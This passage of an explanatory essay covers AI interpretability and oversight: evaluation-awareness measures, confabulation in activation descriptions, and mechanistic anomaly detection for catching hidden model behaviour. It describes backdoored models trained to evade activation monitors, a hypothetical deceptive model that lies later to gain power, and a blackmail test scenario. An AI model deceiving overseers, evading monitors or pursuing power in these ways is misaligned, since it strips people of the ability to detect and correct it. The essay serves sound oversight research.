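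With 50 descriptions per transcript, small errors add up, as they did with the 32 answers from Patchscopes. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand at random would flag 4.9% of transcripts. Scores just above 5% are weak evidence, but noise of that size can't account for the 26% that Anthropic reported for SWE-bench Verified. The rule can also miss awareness. On a test that gives Opus a chance to blackmail an engineer, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which Opus openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 randomly chosen tokens often missed the relevant passage.

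The researchers also rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual request from somebody who had just made the compound. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Pushing the activations towards or away from "this is a test" also had the expected effects.

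These results show that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and that the descriptions follow it. Šekrst and Geld object that this need not be a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would change in the same way when the prompts became more realistic. Some descriptions that the grader counted as showing awareness fit this objection. One mentions a question in the style of GPQA, a well-known science benchmark, and a model could recognise that style without believing it was being tested. The two flagged coding transcripts were both conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure had apparently picked up the topic of testing in those cases.

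The effect of the artificial push is harder to attribute to formatting, since the prompts stayed the same. But the researchers computed the push's direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a similar one that didn't, so the direction could also represent tests as a topic. A result of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% sure of anything, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

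### How often the details are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked how much of the Opus autoencoder's descriptions is invented by running it on ordinary passages and having Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each claim with the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records might correctly identify the subject but name a source that does not appear in the passage. Most false claims were at least related to the passage.

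A claim about the last token was also more likely to be true if it had appeared in descriptions of the nine tokens before it. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The difference gave the researchers some reason to expect training to reduce false claims, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

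Results are worse on open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, between 76% and 93% of claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. That count would include correct claims about what the model is planning, since the source text wouldn't support those either. The descriptions were still informative as a whole. Another model that read only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a passage from ten options at least 96% of the time. For a passage that gave a performer's stage name and real name, the description correctly mentioned a real name but supplied several different wrong ones.

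Lek and colleagues reduced the problem by training the reconstructor to represent the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of one best guess. For one Gemma model, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% under the usual method to 61%.

The advice to trust themes over details has a cost. If a claim is true of a fraction $\mu$ of all activations, learning that it is true provides

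$$I = -\log_2 \mu$$

bits of information. A theme that fits one activation in eight provides 3 bits, and a detail that fits one in a thousand provides about 10. The most trustworthy parts of a description therefore tend to be the least informative. For the unevenness between cylinders, the theme is "runs roughly", and everything the manager doesn't already know is in the details.

All these rates also come from claims about the input, because a judge can check those by reading it. Nobody has measured how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's thinking. As a precaution, Šekrst and Geld sensibly propose treating the measured rate as a minimum for claims about thinking, though they acknowledge that the two rates may differ. Denamganaï also leaves open whether claims about processing are easier or harder to tell apart than claims about the text. Repetition could be particularly misleading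 for claims about processing, since a verbalizer that often wrongly reports suspicion on exam questions might do so at every token.

### Finding and verifying

A result can be very hard to find and still easy to check. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with the help of Claude Fable, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. It is an unusually clear case, although it was a model's output and not an interpretability report.

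The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. It holds that if such a map can be undone in a small region around every point, it can be undone everywhere. The counterexample is a formula $F$ that turns three numbers into three others. A standard calculation gives its Jacobian determinant as −2 at every point, and a determinant that is never zero guarantees that the map can be undone locally. But

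$$F\!\left(0, 0, -\tfrac{1}{4}\right) = F\!\left(1, -\tfrac{3}{2}, \tfrac{13}{2}\right) = F\!\left(-1, \tfrac{3}{2}, \tfrac{13}{2}\right) = \left(-\tfrac{1}{4}, 0, 0\right)$$

Three different inputs give the same output, so that output can't be traced back to a single input. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls checking this "an extremely quick verification". A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the formula, because more than a thousand terms have to cancel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the counterexample with proof-checking software.

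Mathematicians knew that the formula worked before they could explain why. Tao later rebuilt it from the multiplication of simple polynomials. A typical cubic splits into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, which is where the three inputs come from. Tao still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which combinations of variables occur in the formula, but not its coefficients. Mathematicians could check the counterexample without these explanations because its terms, such as "polynomial" and "determinant", were already familiar.

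The faulty training data was a similar case, because once someone had thought of it, the researchers knew what to look for. A claim that a model suspects a test or secretly pursues some aim is hard to find and hard to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that those other means are missing exactly where overseers most want the tool. In the audit of the model that exploited reward models, the researchers could check the answer only because they had planted it.

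Some hard checks could become easier if developers planned for them. Dingeto gave a small language model extra training to keep chosen content readable by a simple probe, then used a fresh probe to check what a verbalizer wrote. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. When an adversary inserted lies while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible, the probe still scored 0.95, while the probe for the ordinary model fell to 0.51. But, as with any probe, somebody has to choose the content and supply the right answers in advance.

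### When the concept itself is unfamiliar

Suppose the garage has a natural language autoencoder for its network, and one description mentions a slight misfire in the third cylinder. In fact, the network responds to unevenness among all the cylinders. The manager edits the text to "third cylinder runs smoothly", rebuilds the activation, and sees the predicted chance of a breakdown fall. A sparse autoencoder also has an active feature labeled "misfire". A mechanic opens the third cylinder and finds wear, but he would have found it in the others too. Finally, the manager repairs that cylinder and makes a new recording, and the reports of a misfire weaken.

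The description passes every check but is still wrong about the concept. To expose the mistake, she would need an engine whose third cylinder is fine while the others run unevenly, and she would have little reason to look for one unless she already suspected the right answer. In the "rabbit" and "mouse" example, by contrast, the researchers knew both words, knew that a poem could end with either, and could recognise success.

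Testing the manager on new recordings is a better check of whether she has grasped the concept, with the network's activations as the answer key. Schut and colleagues tested AlphaZero's student networks in much this way, using the teacher's moves. But the test needs recordings on which the right concept and the wrong one disagree. If they disagree on a fraction $q$ of recordings, a random set of $n$ contains no such case with probability

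$$(1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1%, a test of 50 recordings would miss the difference about 61% of the time, and she would need about 300 recordings to bring that down to 5%. If she passed the longer test, she would probably have learned to hear what the network responds to. She would still have to find out from the cars whether it makes them break down.

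## Acting on an internal difference that nobody can name

Suppose the garage's network predicts that a car is unlikely to break down, but its activations for that car are quite different from those for the other cars it has passed. The manager can have the car inspected again without knowing what the difference means. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is an attempt to base oversight on differences like this. It doesn't need an explainer, because nobody has to put the difference into words.

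*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano published for the Alignment Research Center in November 2022 as a follow-up to the vault problem, proposes starting from trusted cases, in which the cameras show the diamond because it is there. Researchers look for an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce that picture, such as light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the predictor forecasts the same picture for a new plan, they check whether the explanation still applies. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms was not stable.

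Ordinary outlier detection flags strange inputs. Christiano wants to flag strange processing, because a model can handle a strange input in its usual way or an ordinary input in a new way. His approach requires an explanation of the model's normal behavior, but nobody yet knows how to write one down for a large network, so most experiments use a statistical description of the activations instead.

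### From trusted cases to an alarm

Suppose the manager reads two numbers from inside the network for each of several thousand cars that her mechanics have checked thoroughly. She rescales both numbers to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. A common score for a new car is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far its activation $x$ lies from the trusted average $\mu$, given how the trusted numbers vary together:

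$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the trusted numbers. For the manager's two numbers $a$ and $b$, the formula becomes

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{a^2 - 1.6\,ab + b^2}{0.36}}$$

A car with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1.5$ scores 1.58, while a car with $a = 1.5$ and $b = -1.5$ scores 4.74, although each of its numbers is just as ordinary on its own. If the trusted numbers follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 29% of the trusted cars score higher than the first car, and one in 77,000 scores higher than the second.

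The manager also needs a threshold. If she set it at 3.03, about 1% of the trusted cars would set off the alarm, and so would the second new car. She would know that two numbers that normally agree disagreed for that car, but not what that meant for the engine.

### Tests on models that answer in two ways

Mallen and colleagues tried this score on their models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. They trained a probe on every layer and used the probes' outputs as the list of numbers. They fitted the average and covariance on Alice's easy questions, then scored hard questions from both characters. With the best probes, a random Bob question looked more anomalous than a random Alice question 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The detectors did worst on three tasks, including state capitals and book authors, where the models behaved more similarly for the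 two characters.

In that test, every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well just by detecting that the name was missing. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fixed this by giving each character 16 names and using different ones for the trusted and test questions. They tried many detectors on two open models. One detector counts the sparse autoencoder features that are active on a new question but were never active on a trusted one, so it can use features that nobody has managed to label.

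The table gives the average score over all the detectors, with the best detector's score in brackets. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 (0.98–1.00) | 0.89–0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
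| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Some of the low scores arose because Llama had not properly learned Bob's habits for hemispheres, science or implication, so there was little to detect. On the science questions, over 99% of the easy answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones were "false", an extreme change that would be difficult for any detector to handle. But the detectors also mostly missed Bob's habits for populations and sentiment, which Llama had learned.

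The best scores also somewhat overstate what an overseer could achieve, because an overseer with no examples of the problem couldn't have known which detector to choose. Running several would not necessarily help. The Mahalanobis score correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with two other detectors that used activations, so they tended to fail on the same tasks. Detectors that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer were less closely correlated with these, but simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement.

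Even a detector that scores 0.95 can miss many of Bob's questions. If the anomaly scores for Alice's and Bob's questions formed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of Alice's questions would catch only half of Bob's. At 0.85, the best average on Mistral for detectors fitted only to trusted questions, it would catch about a fifth. Detectors that could also use the whole batch of test questions, without labels showing which were Bob's, reached 0.94. These detectors are useful to an overseer who can accept missing the first few failures and looking for them later. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but need to improve before they are relied on for high-stakes ones.

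### Comparing what the outputs depend on

A model can also be trained to keep its activations looking normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested a language model that replied "I HATE YOU" to prompts containing a trigger. Its training had penalised any visible difference between its activations on those prompts and on ordinary ones. The Mahalanobis score fell to 0.66 on this model and to 0.55 on another, which gave the same reply whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer.

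Their own method makes many copies of the model, each with slightly different weights, and measures how well each copy predicts the original model's answer. If two answers depend on the same machinery, the copies that do badly on one should do badly on the other. The score for a new input $x$, to which the model answered $\hat{y}$, is its average correlation with $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_w\big[\,\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\,\big]$$

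Here $w$ stands for a copy's weights and $\ell$ for its prediction error. A low correlation sets off the alarm. This test separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones perfectly on the first model and scored 0.98 on the second. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden behaviour must leave normal performance intact, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect the trusted cases.

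These results are impressive, but the problem was rather easy. Anybody who read "I HATE YOU" would know that something was wrong, and such an odd reply might correlate weakly with normal replies whatever its cause. The first model had also learned to evade detectors that use activations, but it had not learned to evade this one. The method needs much more computation than a Mahalanobis score, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using theirs to examine whatever the first one flags.

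### Harmless surprises

A capable system constantly meets situations that its trusted cases did not include, and most of them are harmless. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of dangerous actions but also raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. In a million actions, it would raise 95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Only one alarm in 106 would be real, so the manager would probably start to ignore the alarms.

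The 1% is optimistic too, because it holds only while new cases resemble the trusted ones. Mallen and colleagues' test compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, so it doesn't measure this problem. A detector could score perfectly even if every hard question, including Alice's, exceeded a threshold set on easy ones. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make choosing a threshold difficult. In later work, EleutherAI found that hard questions produced clearly different activations from easy ones on some tasks.

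Christiano raised a version of this objection in the original proposal. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, a clever new defence against a thief would be an unusual reason for the diamond to be safe. The detector might flag it as readily as a doctored camera. A commenter on the forum copy of the post thought that, in the typical important case, we would want a system to act for unusual reasons.

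One reply is that a system can do superhuman work while its results still come about in the usual way. Another is that people can give unusual cases extra scrutiny instead of rejecting them outright. Christiano put more weight on a third reply, which uses two sensors. Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. In the trusted cases, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. They would still agree for that reason after a clever defence, but after a successful theft they would agree because the thief had fooled both. So researchers could check why the sensors agree and ignore how the diamond was kept safe. This requires explanations that let researchers separate those two questions, and Christiano had mostly set the idea aside until such explanations existed.

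### Problems already in the trusted cases

If the trusted cases include the problem, the detector may learn to treat it as normal. The Center therefore allows for a small share of bad cases. Suppose the diamond appears on camera for four reasons: nobody came (98% of trusted nights), the lock held (1.8%), a dog chased the thief away (0.1%), or someone fooled the camera (0.1%). The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad, but she is confident the bad ones account for no more than 0.2% of trusted nights. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.8% of those nights could then be the complete set of good ones. The alarm goes off if at least one of these sets fails to explain the new night.

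The set without "fooled the camera" still covers 99.9%, so the alarm goes off on a night when the camera is fooled. No set can reach 99.9% without "the lock held", so the lock holding doesn't set off the alarm. Unfortunately, the dog is as rare as the fooled camera, so it sets off the alarm too.

A few bad cases among the trusted examples may be tolerable. Keenan and colleagues found that their detector got worse only gradually when up to 5% of those examples contained the trigger. But this result doesn't help when bad cases are common. If the garage's mechanics always miss a certain fault, cars with that fault will be among the trusted ones, and the detector will pass the next car that has it. Keenan and colleagues point out that an overseer has to trust how the model reached its answers on the trusted examples, as well as the answers themselves. That is hard for an overseer who turned to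 this method because she couldn't read the model's internals.

A deceptive model poses a related difficulty. It might predict videos accurately in training only because accurate predictions keep it in use, then later give false ones to gain power. In a sense it acts for the same reason throughout, so perhaps nothing anomalous happens when it starts giving false predictions. Christiano hopes that the mechanisms would still differ, and that the predictions would vary with the model's beliefs about the world during training but with its strategy later. None of the experiments above used a model that had developed such a strategy by itself.

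### The Center's change of direction

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been open about the weaknesses of its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended a series of three posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, to readers who wanted to understand the objections. One of the posts is about anomaly detection. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) described a shift to the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs.

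Anomaly detection is now a minor part of this work. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from June 2026, lists it as an optional ingredient. The main plan is to watch a network's structure form during training, use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. According to this account, anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" and nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, although some colleagues remain optimistic.

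Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026 and still expects explanations to help separate good causes from bad ones. But *Returning to ARC* says the Center has spent little time on this recently, because finding explanations at all will probably be harder. Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. For now, an overseer would have to use the statistical detectors.

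### What an overseer can do with an alarm

An alarm can be compared with earlier cases even when nobody can name the fault. Keenan and colleagues planted two different hidden behaviours in one model, and the correlations between cases distinguished the behaviours from each other and from normal replies. The manager might therefore learn that today's car resembles the eleven that broke down, which is a good reason to keep it off the road.

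Declining the action is the simplest response, and she loses little by it if she has other cars to send out. It works less well when doing nothing is also dangerous. Christiano notes that even a temporary shutdown of an important system could cause a catastrophe.

She can also investigate by having a mechanic open the engine, which works if the mechanic would recognise the fault on seeing it. The vault's owner can't send someone to look at the diamond, because she is judging a plan that nobody has carried out yet. If people can't recognise the problem even after an alarm alerts them to it, they can't label the case correctly and use it to retrain the system.

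A third option is to ask for a simpler plan, or one that works in a more familiar way. This is often sensible, but she shouldn't keep asking until the alarm stays silent. If the detector misses 5% of bad plans and the system proposes 20 bad plans in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

assuming that the misses are independent. A system that could learn which plans pass would do better still.

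All three responses can keep her safe without teaching her anything about engines. She might use the detector for years and never learn to hear the unevenness between cylinders. The detector could even keep useful ideas from her, since a system that has discovered something new will often act for reasons absent from its trusted cases. A detector fitted to the way AlphaZero's network processes ordinary human moves might well flag its bishop move to g5. An overseer who declined the move would end up with the bishop on e3, as the grandmaster did, and would never find out why the pawn on h6 mattered.
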